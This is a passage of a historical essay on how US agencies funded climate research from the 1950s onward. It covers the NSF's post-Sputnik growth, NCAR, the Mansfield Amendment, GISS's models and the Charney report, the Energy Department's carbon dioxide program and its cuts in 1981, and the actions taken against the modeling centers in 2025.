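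| Fiscal year | Research | Education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 8.9 | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| 1957 | 22.0 | 14.3 | 38.6 |
| 1958 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 49.5 |
| 1959 | 66.3 | 61.3 | 132.9 |
| 1964 | 240.0 | 102.6 | 354.6 |

The NSF's 1959 budget was more than ten times its 1955 budget, but Sputnik explains only part of the increase. The budget had already tripled by fiscal 1957, which ended three months before the launch. Almost half of the 1959 money was for education, but research funding still more than doubled in a single year.

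George Veronis, then at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, later wrote that within a year of Sputnik, agencies could support "any reasonable proposal" to help the country catch up. A general ONR grant already supported his group and left the staff free to teach summer students how air and water move on a rotating planet. They decided to turn this teaching into a formal course, and on March 31, 1959, the institution asked the NSF for $11,500, with a budget of a few lines. The course began on June 15. Wexler attended the following summer and asked the organizers to treat him as a student.

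In that case the Navy had paid for the staff, and the NSF paid for the next step. Researchers could move between the two funders fairly easily because former Navy officials had largely built the NSF. Its first director, Alan Waterman, had been the ONR's chief scientist. According to Mazuzan's *The National Science Foundation*, Waterman also recruited his deputy, general counsel and two division heads from the Navy. The NSF also copied many of the ONR's methods, including asking eminent scientists to judge proposals.

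Funding gradually became less flexible. In the 1950s, officials at the ONR and the IGY committee could give money to scientists they trusted. By the 1980s, formal reviews and stricter oversight had replaced most of this. AIP thinks this happened mainly because science had grown too large for a few leaders to know everyone in their field. If so, military funding would probably have become more formal too.

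### A national center with its own modelers

Particle accelerators were too expensive for any one university, so physicists had groups of universities run them jointly. Meteorologists copied the arrangement. In 1960 Congress established the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, with 14 universities as its first members. The NSF paid for it, and a nonprofit corporation set up by the universities managed it.

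NCAR's budget had a separate line for computer modeling from the beginning. The American Institute of Physics says that expensive computer studies of climate therefore "went forward as a matter of course". University scientists usually had to win a new grant every few years, but NCAR's modelers already had salaries and a computer, so they could study the climate without first persuading anyone in Washington that it was changing.

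Warren Washington, who joined NCAR in 1963, recalls in UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR* that the founder, Walter Roberts, told him to spend about half his time on work suited to a national center and the other half on whatever interested him. His immediate boss, Philip Thompson, thought his own job was mainly to hire the best people and give them the tools they needed. In May 1964, Washington and his colleague Akira Kasahara proposed a new computer model of the atmosphere to Thompson over lunch. Washington recalled that nobody had explicitly told them to build one before then. Thompson told them to get started, and NCAR decided to buy a Control Data 3600 computer to run the model.

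The Kasahara–Washington model was a global general circulation model. It divided the atmosphere into layers by height, while most other groups used pressure. The scientists spent much of their early effort testing different ways to solve the equations. With this model, NCAR joined the Weather Bureau, UCLA and Livermore as a center for climate modeling.

Forecasting was still an important reason for governments to pay for such models. In the summer of 1964, Jule Charney led an urgent project at NCAR to find out how far ahead anyone could predict the weather, even with perfect data. Governments wanted the answer before they invested in a better worldwide observing system. NCAR's model was not ready, so Charney's team used UCLA's.

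Adjusted for inflation, federal spending on meteorological research grew sixfold between 1958 and 1967, then barely grew for the next two decades. The modelers at NCAR kept their funding, but dependence on federal money left the center vulnerable when the government turned against climate research in 2025.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Military officers became less interested in basic science during the 1960s, and Congress increasingly wanted the armed services to fund only what they needed. Congress made this a legal requirement in November 1969, when Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* barred the Defense Department from funding any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". People called the provision the Mansfield Amendment, after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield.

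Mansfield said the Defense Department had spent $400 million in the past year on research unrelated to its mission. Defense officials replied, Physics Today reported, that this was the total for all relatively basic research, much of it related to current or possible military needs. The same disagreement could have arisen over Revelle's contracts, which had paid for work on both carbon dioxide and radioactive waste.

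In June 1970, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* that the services had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. About half of these were due to receive money in fiscal 1970, a total of $8.8 million, or roughly 2% of the research budget. The long-term loss was larger, because the services often supported a project for many years. The Air Force, for example, had already spent nearly $19 million on 72 projects that were to receive $3.9 million that year.

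The Defense Department had given no common guidance, so decisions varied widely. The Navy's first review disqualified 5 of 200 general physics projects, and its final review disqualified 47. The Navy also ended a 14-year study on preventing tooth decay, because most sailors did not stay in the service long enough to make it relevant. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, which was about to take on RAND's climate model, disqualified no projects. None of the examples GAO described in detail concerned weather or climate.

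These figures probably understate the pressure on researchers, since a list of canceled projects omits proposals that scientists never made or officials never considered. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that the department was even applying the test to money left over from earlier years, which the law did not require. In May 1970 the House voted to drop the restriction for the next year. A later version of the law, reproduced in Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016), requires only that the research have, in the Secretary of Defense's opinion, a "potential relationship" to a military function.

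The NSF's budget request for 1971 included more money to pick up good projects that the Defense Department and other agencies had dropped. The NSF could not have done this on a large scale in 1955, when its entire budget was $12.5 million. By 1970 its budget was many times larger, and military money had helped produce trained researchers, working models and published results that civilian reviewers could judge. Congress had expanded the NSF to compete with the Soviet Union, without any particular concern about warming, and climate scientists were lucky that most of the expansion came before the Mansfield Amendment.

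The armed services never withdrew completely. For decades, scientists studying how warming might affect the Antarctic ice sheets relied on bases the Navy had built there for the International Geophysical Year (IGY).

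## Why did a NASA institute for planetary science model Earth's climate?

NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS) turned to Earth's climate partly because money for studying other planets was running out. Its scientists could calculate how radiation passes through an atmosphere, which is much the same problem on Earth as on Venus. NASA also wanted to use satellite data to improve weather forecasts, and that project gave GISS its first model of Earth's atmosphere. By 1979 GISS had a climate model to compare with the one at GFDL, the Weather Bureau's former laboratory.

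### A space office in New York

Congress created NASA in 1958, amid alarm over Sputnik. Robert Jastrow, a nuclear physicist, joined in its first month. He had worked out where satellites would fall as a consultant at the Naval Research Laboratory. According to NASA's *Dr. Robert Jastrow, 1925-2008* (2008), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had demanded the return of Sputnik's rocket casing, which he said had landed in Alaska. Jastrow went to a meeting in Moscow and showed that it had come down somewhere between Siberia and China.

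In 1961 Jastrow persuaded NASA to let him set up an institute near Columbia University. NASA's *About GISS* describes the institute's original purpose as basic research in space science, including the stars, the origin of the solar system and the atmospheres of the planets. Earth was one of those planets, but the institute had no particular duty to study its climate.

Jastrow kept the permanent staff small and relied heavily on students and young researchers on short appointments. James Hansen, who succeeded him as director, says this arrangement let the institute change direction as NASA's aims changed.

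### The clouds of Venus

In December 1963 Hansen, then a graduate student in Iowa, watched a lunar eclipse. Sunlight bent by the Earth's atmosphere usually keeps the eclipsed moon faintly visible, but this time the moon disappeared. Mount Agung, a volcano in Indonesia, had erupted earlier that year and filled the upper air with haze. In *Interview of James Hansen* (Weart, 2000), Hansen recalled calculating how the haze had dimmed the light. James Van Allen, the head of the physics department, then suggested that he look at new data on Venus.

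Venus was surprisingly hot. Carl Sagan had proposed a carbon dioxide greenhouse effect as the reason, while Hansen's thesis explored whether dust could be trapping heat from inside the planet. Hansen later admitted that his idea was not very likely, but it led him to Syukuro Manabe's papers on calculating an atmosphere's temperature. He found Manabe's method too complicated to use before his deadline.

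Hansen came to GISS in 1967. A year later the institute acquired an IBM computer that he remembers as the fastest in the world, and he used it to study how sunlight scatters in clouds. His technique, the doubling method, starts with a layer so thin that its effect on light is easy to calculate. The computer then stacks two such layers, allows for light bouncing between them, and treats the result as a single layer. After twenty doublings, the layer is about a million times as thick as the first.

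Scattering also polarizes light, so its waves vibrate more in some directions than in others. The pattern depends on the size and shape of the cloud particles and on how strongly they bend light. Hansen compared his calculations with observations of Venus and found that its clouds consisted of round droplets about a micron in size. Their refractive index, which measures the bending, fell from 1.46 in ultraviolet light to 1.43 in the near infrared. Those values fit sulfuric acid, but a leading expert told him it was implausible, and Hansen published without naming the substance. Another scientist, Andrew Young, identified it as sulfuric acid.

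### Better forecasts from satellites

In the early 1970s Jastrow saw that little funding was left for planetary science, so he looked for practical work on Earth and chose weather forecasting with satellite data. Edwards reports that in 1972 the institute adopted the general circulation model that Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had built at UCLA. Jule Charney, who had led the Princeton forecasting group, was one of the project's advisers.

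Hansen and his colleague Andrew Lacis wrote the part of the model that calculated how air and ground absorb sunlight. The doubling method would have used more computer time than the rest of the model combined, so they ran it separately and fitted simple formulas to the results. With these formulas, the model could estimate absorption from the amounts of ozone and water vapor. Many other groups adopted the formulas.

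The forecasting project had given Hansen and Lacis a working model. For Hansen's own climate model, they kept Arakawa's method for calculating the winds but replaced the radiation calculations with more accurate ones. Forecasting had not needed the extra accuracy, because small errors in the radiation matter much less over a few days than over years.

Hansen was still mainly interested in planets and had an instrument to build for a spacecraft to Venus. In *Sophie's Planet #8* (Hansen, 2020), he writes that it took "three big pushes" to turn his attention to Earth. Weather prediction was the first and ozone the second.

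### Trace gases and a volcano

Ozone in the stratosphere protects people from ultraviolet light. In the early 1970s scientists worried first that exhaust from supersonic aircraft would destroy it, and then that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would. Changes in ozone might also affect the climate, so ozone research needed climate modelers. Hansen could not get planetary science funding for his staff, so he proposed a three-dimensional model for studying ozone.

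He also tried to recruit Yuk Yung, a young chemist at Harvard, and arranged a dinner for him with Jastrow, who did not turn up. Yung did not take the job, but he persuaded Hansen's group to work with him on greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. Another scientist, Veerabhadran Ramanathan, had recently shown that CFCs trap heat directly.

Their 1976 paper, with Wei-Chung Wang as first author, modeled the atmosphere as a single column of air, as Manabe had. In the model, doubling nitrous oxide warmed the surface by 0.7 °C, doubling methane by 0.3 °C and doubling ammonia by 0.1 °C. These gases are much scarcer than carbon dioxide, but they absorb infrared radiation at wavelengths where the air is otherwise fairly transparent. Forecasts that counted only carbon dioxide were therefore likely to underestimate future warming.

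Hansen then returned to Agung. The eruption had reduced the sunlight reaching the ground, so he could test whether the column model gave the right cooling. His group published the comparison in 1978. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Earth is Cooling…No It's Warming*, the simple model accurately reproduced the dip of a few tenths of a degree in tropical temperatures.

The Agung test provided useful evidence because modelers cannot experiment on the real atmosphere. But volcanic haze clears within a few years, while carbon dioxide builds up for decades, so a model could pass the test and still be wrong about how clouds or the deep ocean respond to lasting warming.

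NASA's administrator had read the Agung paper and wanted the agency to be ready for the next large eruption, so researchers at another NASA center were prepared when El Chichón erupted in Mexico in 1982. They predicted cooling, but a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, raised global temperatures instead.

### Outsiders with a coarse grid

Hansen and his colleagues adapted the weather model to climate partly in their spare time, according to SpaceNews. In 1976 Hansen asked NASA headquarters for money for the work. He argued that a climate model needs to represent the large eddies that carry heat around the globe, but not individual storms in detail, so its grid points could be about 1,000 km apart, compared with about 500 km in GFDL's model.

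According to the American Institute of Physics, the coarse grid made the model about ten times faster than some of its rivals, so the group could run it many times and change one thing at a time. Other modelers had found that coarse grids gave poor results. Hansen thought the cause was the artificial friction they added to keep their calculations stable, which became too strong when the grid points were far apart. Arakawa's method did not need this friction. Referees took a long time to accept this, and the group did not publish the model until 1983.

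Joseph Smagorinsky, who had run GFDL, had wider doubts. He told Weart (1989) that everyone in the GISS group came from outside meteorology. He thought they understood basic physical processes very well but lacked a feel for designing experiments and judging which results were reasonable, and that some of their work had been misleading. He gave no examples, and he was talking about a rival laboratory. His praise seems well founded, since the institute's main contributions were in radiation. His criticism is harder to check, though Hansen suspected for years that his own model warmed too much.

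### Five days at Woods Hole

In 1979 President Carter's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the evidence on carbon dioxide. Carter had urged Americans to burn more coal, which releases more carbon dioxide than oil or gas for the same energy. Charney chaired a group of nine scientists, who met at Woods Hole for five days in July. The group included Arakawa; Bert Bolin, who had worked out how slowly the sea absorbs carbon dioxide; and Cecil Leith, who had built the Livermore model. John Perry, formerly of the Pentagon's Nile Blue program, was on the staff.

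Charney narrowed the question to how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The group's report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), first answers it as Plass had, by taking the extra heat that the added carbon dioxide traps and dividing it by the extra heat that Earth sends to space for each degree of warming.

Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square meter. If nothing else changed, each degree of warming would send about 4 more watts per square meter to space, so the Earth would warm by 1 °C. Extra water vapor cuts that loss to about 2 watts per degree, which doubles the warming to 2 °C. Melting snow and ice cut it further, to about 1.7 watts, which gives 2.4 °C. Uncertainty in the feedbacks made anything from 1.6 to 4.5 °C possible.

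The 4-watt figure for trapped heat was the most reliable part, within about 25%, because physicists had spent two decades improving the radiation calculations. A study led by Gordon MacDonald earlier that year had used rough methods and put the figure far too high, at 6 to 8 watts.

Charney's group relied mainly on three simulations from GFDL and two from GISS. Only the oldest, Manabe and Wetherald's from 1975, had been published. One of the GISS results came from a research proposal.

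| Simulation | Geography | Seasons | Clouds can change | Warming for doubled CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFDL, published 1975 | Simplified | No | No | About 3 °C |
| GFDL, second version | Simplified | No | Yes | About 3 °C |
| GFDL, global version | Realistic | Yes | No | About 2 °C |
| GISS, with seasons | Realistic | Yes | Yes | 3.5 °C |
| GISS, without seasons | Realistic | No | Yes | 3.9 °C |

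Hansen recalls in *Charney's Puzzle* (2024) that Charney was pleased the models disagreed, because he could look for the reasons. Charney questioned Hansen by speakerphone, and the group identified two likely errors in each model.

One error was in how the models treated rising air. In the GISS model, rising clouds did not mix with the drier air around them, so they carried moisture too high, where it traps more heat. GFDL's simpler rule probably did not carry moisture high enough. When Hansen's group tested GFDL's rule in the GISS model, much less water vapor and cloud reached high levels. The other error was in the snow and ice, which extended too far toward the equator in the GISS model and not far enough in GFDL's simplified versions. Melting therefore had too much effect in the GISS model and too little in GFDL's.

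Both errors probably made GISS's warming too high and GFDL's too low. Charney's group therefore took 2 °C from GFDL as a lower limit and 3.5 °C from the more realistic GISS run as an upper limit. They then subtracted 0.5 °C from the lower limit as a margin for error and added 1 °C to the upper limit because they knew so little about high clouds. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with a most likely value near 3 °C.

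The report calls the limits "at best informed guesses". According to Hansen, Charney later explained that he meant there was at least a 50% chance that the true value was in the range. The group also warned that the ocean could delay the warming by decades. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's climate board, wrote in the foreword that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

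### What the second model added

With GFDL's results alone, Charney's group would have had a range of about 2 to 3 °C. The GISS results made the group less certain of the exact figure but more certain that the warming would be substantial, because the two laboratories had represented clouds, snow and winds differently and both had found at least 2 °C. A programming mistake or an odd assumption at one laboratory could not easily explain both results.

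The disagreement also helped scientists see that clouds were the main problem. Hansen's group took three more years to measure the feedbacks in its model. Water vapor and ice together raised the warming from 1.2 to 2.4 °C, and changes in cloud accounted for most of the rest, up to about 4 °C. GFDL's global version held its clouds fixed and reached 2 °C, so the two models agreed fairly well on water vapor and ice.

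But the models could still share a mistake. Neither included ocean currents, and both treated clouds crudely. Arakawa, who examined the model results for the group, had also designed the core of the GISS model, so the reviewers were not complete outsiders. A third model of the same kind might not have helped much to reveal a shared mistake. Charney's group instead checked the results against much simpler calculations, in which they could follow every step, and these gave similar warming.

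A second Academy panel, which included both Hansen and Manabe, kept the same range (Smagorinsky, Armi and colleagues, 1982). Later estimates used many more models and much better observations, but for decades they barely narrowed the range. In 2021 the "very likely" range was 2 to 5 °C.

### Carbon dioxide as the main subject

Charney's interest may have helped Hansen win support from NASA, which soon gave his group $100,000 for carbon dioxide research and approved $230,000 a year to follow. NASA also funded his cloud research, initially at $100,000 a year. Hansen had worried that Jastrow would ask why he was not working on what Hansen calls the "farmers' forecast", but now he could point to a grant.

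In 1981 he and six colleagues published a paper in *Science* on carbon dioxide, using the column model to show how much the predicted warming depended on each assumption. Skeptical Science's *Lessons from Past Predictions* quotes the results for doubled carbon dioxide. The surface warmed by 1.9 °C if clouds stayed at a fixed height, and by 2.8 °C if they rose as the air warmed and so stayed at the same temperature. Clouds that stay at the same temperature send no extra heat to space, so the ground and lower air have to warm more to restore the balance. Another version, in which the upper air warmed more than the ground, gave only 1.4 °C.

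The group also needed real temperatures to compare with its calculations. The best existing record covered only the northern hemisphere, which had cooled since the 1940s. The southern hemisphere had few weather stations, but Hansen was used to drawing conclusions about Venus from far fewer measurements. He compared neighboring stations to find how large an area each could represent, then averaged the areas. The paper found that the world had warmed by about 0.4 °C in a century, half of it since the mid-1960s.

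The calculated temperatures matched the record fairly well once the group included volcanic dust and changes in the sun's output. The Agung test gave some support for the volcanic effect. The solar effect had weaker support because nobody knew how much the sun's output had varied, and the American Institute of Physics calls adjusting the assumed output to fit the record "dangerously close to fudging".

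The paper's forecast was a better test because the group could not adjust it afterwards. The group projected roughly another half a degree of warming by 2020. GISS counts this as correct, although the temperature record it still keeps shows somewhat more warming.

*The New York Times* covered the paper on its front page. Hansen became director of GISS the same year, but the Energy Department withdrew its promise to support his modeling.

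## Was carbon dioxide research safer under its own name or inside a host agency?

Carbon dioxide research was usually safer inside an agency that needed it for another purpose, though it was never completely safe. The best comparison comes from the early 1980s. The Energy Department had a program openly devoted to carbon dioxide, while modelers at GFDL, NCAR and GISS drew on budgets for weather, basic science and space. When the Reagan administration took office in 1981, it abruptly cut the Energy Department's program. The modelers had tight budgets but kept working. In 2025, however, the Trump administration moved against all three modeling centers.

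### A letter about coal

In March 1975 Michael MacCracken, who had worked on Cecil Leith's atmospheric model at the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote to a colleague at the Energy Research and Development Administration, a new agency that had just taken over the AEC's laboratories, including Livermore. According to AIP, MacCracken worried that the agency and the power companies wanted to rely on coal for the next century without paying enough attention to carbon dioxide. The concentration had already risen from 290 parts per million in the 1800s to 325. He asked the agency to consider this when planning the next generation's energy.

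The energy agency had a better reason to pay for this research than the Navy ever did. If the country later had to burn less coal because of carbon dioxide, much of the money spent on mines and power stations would be wasted.

Some people around the agency also had a reason to hope for a particular answer. Alvin Weinberg, a leading figure in nuclear energy, wanted more nuclear power, and reactors emit hardly any carbon dioxide. In 1974 he argued that the climate limited how much energy the world could produce. He called this "everyone's problem, and therefore no one's problem" and proposed permanent institutes to study it. He was still right that nobody was responsible for the subject. The American Institute of Physics notes that no institution had a budget line for studying how carbon moves between the air, the sea and living things.

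In March 1977 the agency held a workshop in Miami Beach, where Syukuro Manabe spoke about climate models. Participants agreed that the possible effects of carbon dioxide were unprecedented and that research in many areas was much too slow to give answers in time. Two months later James Liverman, an official at the agency, told the White House budget office that the work might grow into the largest international environmental research program ever attempted. President Carter's appointees there were sympathetic. When the agency became part of the new Department of Energy later that year, the department set up an Office of Carbon Dioxide Effects Research and Assessment under David Slade.

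### The five-part plan

The U.S. Department of Energy's *A Comprehensive Plan for Carbon Dioxide Effects Research and Assessment* (1978) gives the program's goal as predicting the costs of rising carbon dioxide well enough for governments to make decisions about fossil fuels. It divides the problem into five questions:

1. How much carbon dioxide will the air contain?
2. How will that change the climate?
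3. How will the changes affect plants, animals, ice and oceans?
4. How will they affect human societies?
5. What could people do to prevent them?

Two NOAA scientists, Lester Machta and William Elliott, wrote the plan from papers by specialists in each field. They worked in NOAA's Air Resources Laboratories. According to AIP, the laboratories' carbon dioxide monitoring grew out of a unit the Weather Bureau had created in 1948 to help the AEC track fallout. The first federal program devoted to carbon dioxide therefore owed much to people, including MacCracken, who had come to the subject through weapons work.

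Machta and Elliott estimated the cost of answering the first two questions. Their figures are in millions of 1977 dollars a year, on top of what agencies were already spending.

| Research | At first | At full scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of carbon dioxide, including forests and soils | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| Measuring carbon dioxide in the air | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Uptake by the ocean | 0.46 | 8.50 |
| Uptake by plants, and models of the carbon cycle | 0.08 | 1.20 |
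| Climate models and past climates | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| Total | 2.11 | 16.02 |

More than half of the full-scale budget was for ocean research, because answering Revelle's old question about how fast deep water mixes required ships. Climate models got much less, because other agencies were already paying for most of that work and the planners doubted that anyone could train new modeling groups quickly. They preferred to give existing groups extra money for carbon dioxide work, so the new program would depend on modelers whom other agencies had supported for years.

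The paper proposed studying the effects on society before a reliable climate forecast was available. It suggested that climatologists invent perhaps half a dozen plausible future climates, so that farming experts and economists could start work. It argued that governments would burn less fossil fuel only if they believed that the costs of carbon dioxide were greater than the benefits of the fuel, which climate models alone could not show.

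### Trouble before 1981

Slade's office had opponents from the start. The Energy Department had spent $1.5 million on carbon dioxide research in 1977, and some of its officials wanted as much as $30 million a year. Other agencies objected, and so did the National Academy's new Climate Research Board, whose members thought the plan poorly designed and too ambitious. In 1978 Congress made NOAA the lead agency for climate research. The Energy Department won larger increases anyway, although some of the money described as new came from existing programs.

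A bigger difficulty was that the department also promoted fossil fuels. In July 1979 Carter proposed spending $88 billion to make liquid fuel from coal and shale. Such fuel releases more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil because making it uses a lot of energy. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, quote a letter of protest from the ecologist George Woodwell to Ruth Clusen, the department's assistant secretary for environment. According to Woodwell, Clusen had said the fuel program would add only about 1% to world carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 and called this insignificant. Slade's office was part of Clusen's division. The energy secretary at the time, James Schlesinger, was openly skeptical about global warming.

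So even under a friendly president, the department both needed the research and had reason to dislike some of the likely results, a conflict the Navy never had when it funded Revelle.

Scientists had their own complaints. The geochemist Wallace Broecker gave the program a "B" in a 1980 letter to a senator and criticized its organization. Elliott wrote in his journal that Slade wanted status in the bureaucracy. But both critics wanted the research to continue, and Broecker asked for "the maximum possible effort".

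In the summer of 1980 the JASONs, a group of academic scientists who mainly advise the government on defense, reviewed the program. They saw nothing that would require large-scale government action in the next five to ten years, but they wanted several new measurements to start immediately. They pointed out that the problem would have been much clearer if someone had begun measuring carbon dioxide reliably in 1900 instead of 1958.

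One of their proposals was to measure oxygen in the air to within one part per million. Burning fuel uses oxygen and growing plants release it, while the sea can absorb carbon dioxide without releasing oxygen. Comparing changes in the two gases can therefore show how much of the missing carbon has gone into plants and how much into the sea.

The JASONs were less interested in paying for more computer modeling. Modelers had adjusted their models to reproduce the present climate, so a good match with that climate did not show that the models could predict a different one. The reviewers preferred to test the existing models on past climates or seasonal forecasts. They made no specific recommendation about economic and social studies, except that someone should do enough of them to keep long-range planning in mind. Those studies suffered most the following year.

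### "A high level policy decision"

Ronald Reagan had promised during his campaign to cut the Energy Department, and his budget officials had no interest in Slade's program. AIP's *Initial Conditions Episode 3* (2022) describes how the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's largest general scientific society, learned of their lack of interest.

In October 1980 the department asked the AAAS for a proposal on the next stage of its climate work, including the social and economic risks. David Burns, who ran the society's climate project, spent nine months recruiting experts and writing drafts, with the department's encouragement. In mid-1981 the department turned the proposal down. When Burns telephoned, Slade read him a prepared statement. Slade said that there was nothing wrong with the proposal and that the cut was "the result of a high level policy decision",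 and his colleagues would say almost nothing.

Burns wrote to Revelle that the suddenness had done the most damage. With some warning, he could have spent those nine months looking for other funders.

James Hansen lost his promised support a few months later, after his group's 1981 paper made the front page, and he had to lay off five people at GISS. But NASA still paid for the institute, and Hansen remained its director. The following March he testified before Congress about the paper's findings and his model's predictions. The AAAS project had no comparable host for its social and economic work.

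That summer Al Gore, a young congressman who had taken a course from Revelle at Harvard, held a hearing on the cuts. Douglas Pewitt, a Reagan appointee at the department, told him that scientists stirred up concern to get more money. The suspicion had some basis, since nearly every expert panel for 25 years had recommended more research. But according to Gore, Pewitt also said he expected to ask for a larger carbon dioxide budget.

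### What continued under Koomanoff

The program's physical research continued, although AIP describes the program as ending in 1981. The program did lose its original office and director, along with much of its research on economic and social effects. In August 1981 Frederick Koomanoff took over what the department now called the Carbon Dioxide Research Division. He explained its work at a House hearing in March 1982, alongside James Kane, the department's deputy director of energy research.

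The available budget figures do not all cover the same things, so they give only a rough idea of the program's size.

| Year | What the figure covers | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | All the department's carbon dioxide research | 1.5 |
| 1980 | Carbon cycle only | 3.8 |
| 1982 | Whole program | 12 |
| 1983 | Whole program, as the administration requested | 8 |

The 1980 figure comes from a revised plan, the U.S. Department of Energy's *A Comprehensive Plan for Carbon Dioxide Effects Research and Assessment* (1980), which proposed that carbon-cycle spending reach $8.4 million by 1984. Because of inflation, $12 million in 1982 bought about as much as $7.5 million had in 1977, so the whole program was less than half the size that Machta and Elliott had proposed for the first two of their five questions.

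Gore and his co-chairman, James Scheuer, asked why the administration was requesting a third less money when the evidence was getting stronger. Kane agreed that the problem was important. He said the department would protect the central science and postpone studies of the consequences, because nobody could yet forecast a region's climate well enough to make those studies useful.

Some of the saving was real. The department had spent $2 million in 1981 on an expedition to trace how water mixes in the North Atlantic, and the NSF had contributed a similar amount. By 1982 the ships had collected most of the samples, and analyzing them cost only about half a million dollars a year.

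Kane also argued that money was not the main limit. He said that an agency that rejects fewer than about half of its proposals is probably funding poor work, and that Koomanoff was not rejecting many. This test is reasonable in normal times but less convincing here. A year earlier, the department had encouraged the AAAS for nine months and then refused to pay, so other scientists may have decided not to apply.

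The division now concentrated on the carbon cycle, climate prediction (including how to tell when warming had begun), and the direct effect of carbon dioxide on plants, which use it to grow. Koomanoff had doubled the budget for the plant research. That work addressed a real gap in the science, but it was also the research most likely to produce good news, and the department gave up much of its work on the costs of warming at the same time.

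Koomanoff also reported that growth in carbon dioxide emissions from fuel had slowed from about 4.5% a year before 1973 to about 2.25% a year since. At the slower rate, the concentration would reach 600 parts per million in about 100 years instead of 50. He added that the research was just as urgent, because nobody knew what level was acceptable. The estimate has held up well. The concentration was about 427 parts per million in 2025, and at recent rates it would reach 600 late in this century.

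The division saved money by borrowing from other agencies. Scientists at one of the department's laboratories thought they could work out past carbon dioxide levels from old photographs of the sun's spectrum, in which the gas leaves dark lines. They found 250 of these photographs, on glass plates, in the cellar of an Arizona observatory that astronomers had abandoned in 1925. NOAA lent a camera to copy the plates, and NASA had the equipment to digitize them.

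By the end of 1985 the division had published four long reviews, covering the carbon cycle, predictions of climate change, ways of detecting it, and the response of plants. MacCracken, whose letter had helped start the program ten years earlier, co-edited the two on climate. Two shorter companion reports covered ice and sea level, and what researchers would need to know before studying effects on farming, water, fisheries, forests and health. The division also set up a data center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and helped pay for the global temperature record that Phil Jones and Tom Wigley were compiling in England. None of this replaced the study of social and economic risks that the AAAS had planned.

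### Modelers with other employers

Money was also tight at the modeling centers in the 1980s. According to the American Institute of Physics, the NSF's total budget was no higher in 1985 than in 1965. Cuts at NASA and NOAA were so severe that weather satellites launched in the 2000s still used 1970s technology. But climate modeling was part of the regular work at GFDL and NCAR, and nobody suddenly ended it. By the end of the decade, Manabe's group at GFDL had a kind of model that Charney's group had lacked in 1979, with gradually rising carbon dioxide and a moving ocean that delayed the warming.

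Keeling's experience suggests that a lack of political attention does not explain why the modelers were safe. In the early 1960s hardly any politicians had heard of his carbon dioxide measurements, and the Weather Bureau paid for part of the work. Then Congress cut the Bureau's budget, and the Bureau had to stop paying for research not directly related to forecasting.

Keeling had to give up his continuous measurements in Antarctica. Staff at Mauna Loa heard that the observatory would probably close. In the spring of 1964 the instrument there broke down, leaving a gap in his graph. The NSF provided enough money to keep the measurements going, but its officials later warned him that they would not pay for "routine monitoring" forever.

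The Bureau dropped Keeling's work because forecasters did not use it, not because anyone in Washington was attacking it. In 1973 NOAA took over running the observatory, using a budget for "inadvertent climate modification". Officials had also placed the monitoring under air quality because they had no better place for it. By then public concern about pollution had given the government a reason to measure what was in the air.

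### Hard to see, or needed?

A program might survive because its opponents don't notice it, or because its host agency would be worse off without it. Often both reasons apply, but in a few cases only one does.

| Work | Could opponents easily see it? | Did the host need it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeling's measurements, 1963–64 | No | Not for forecasting | The Weather Bureau stopped paying, and the NSF saved part of the work |
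| Energy Department's physical research, 1981–85 | Yes | Yes, for planning energy supplies | Continued after cuts |
| Energy Department's social and economic studies, 1981 | Yes | Officials said they could wait | Mostly ended |
| Modeling at GFDL and NCAR, 1981–85 | Less easily | Yes | Continued on tight budgets |

The host agency's need for the research explains these outcomes better than obscurity does. Keeling's measurements were obscure, but he still nearly lost them. Koomanoff's division had "carbon dioxide" in its name and survived under an administration that disliked the subject.

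This explanation needs evidence from the time, because anyone can say afterwards that whatever survived must have been needed. Such evidence exists for the Energy Department. Late in 1981 the department's research advisory board had ranked carbon dioxide near the top of its priorities and recommended more money. Melvin Calvin, a chemist on the board, explained that members saw the gas as a possible "show-stopper" for expanded use of fossil fuels. The department could not sensibly plan for coal without knowing whether that was true.

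Yet Kane admitted that the board's advice had no effect on the amount he requested for 1983. The need for the research may have kept the division alive, but it did not determine the division's budget. Congress had some influence on that budget. The American Institute of Physics says Gore's hearings and the newspaper stories about them embarrassed the administration into giving up the worst of its planned cuts.

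Having its own name helped the program here. Carbon dioxide research had its own budget, so Gore could ask why it was falling from $12 million to $8 million. If NOAA had quietly moved one programmer at GFDL from climate to hurricanes, probably no congressman would have known.

A named program can also fund research that no host agency wants, such as the North Atlantic expedition and the social studies, which did not fit easily into weather forecasting or space science. But a program set up to investigate one problem is easier to declare finished than a laboratory like GFDL, which studied the atmosphere in general. At the 1982 hearing Robert Walker, a Republican congressman, complained that witnesses had been showing him the same charts for five years. He wondered how often scientists had to confirm a problem before the government either acted on it or simply monitored it. Gore replied that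 the remedies would be so drastic that the public would want more certainty first.

### The modeling centers since 2025

By 2025 GFDL, NCAR and GISS were famous for their climate research, so they could no longer rely on going unnoticed. All three still did work their hosts needed. Since 2019, for example, the National Weather Service's main global forecasting model has calculated the movement of air with a method GFDL developed.

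The Trump administration acted against GISS and GFDL first. In April 2025 it canceled the lease on GISS's offices in New York, and the staff had to leave by the end of May. The institute kept its name, and its researchers began working from home. The same month the Commerce Department, which includes NOAA, ended about $4 million in funding for Princeton University, saying the research contributed to "climate anxiety". Some of that money was for scientists who worked with GFDL.

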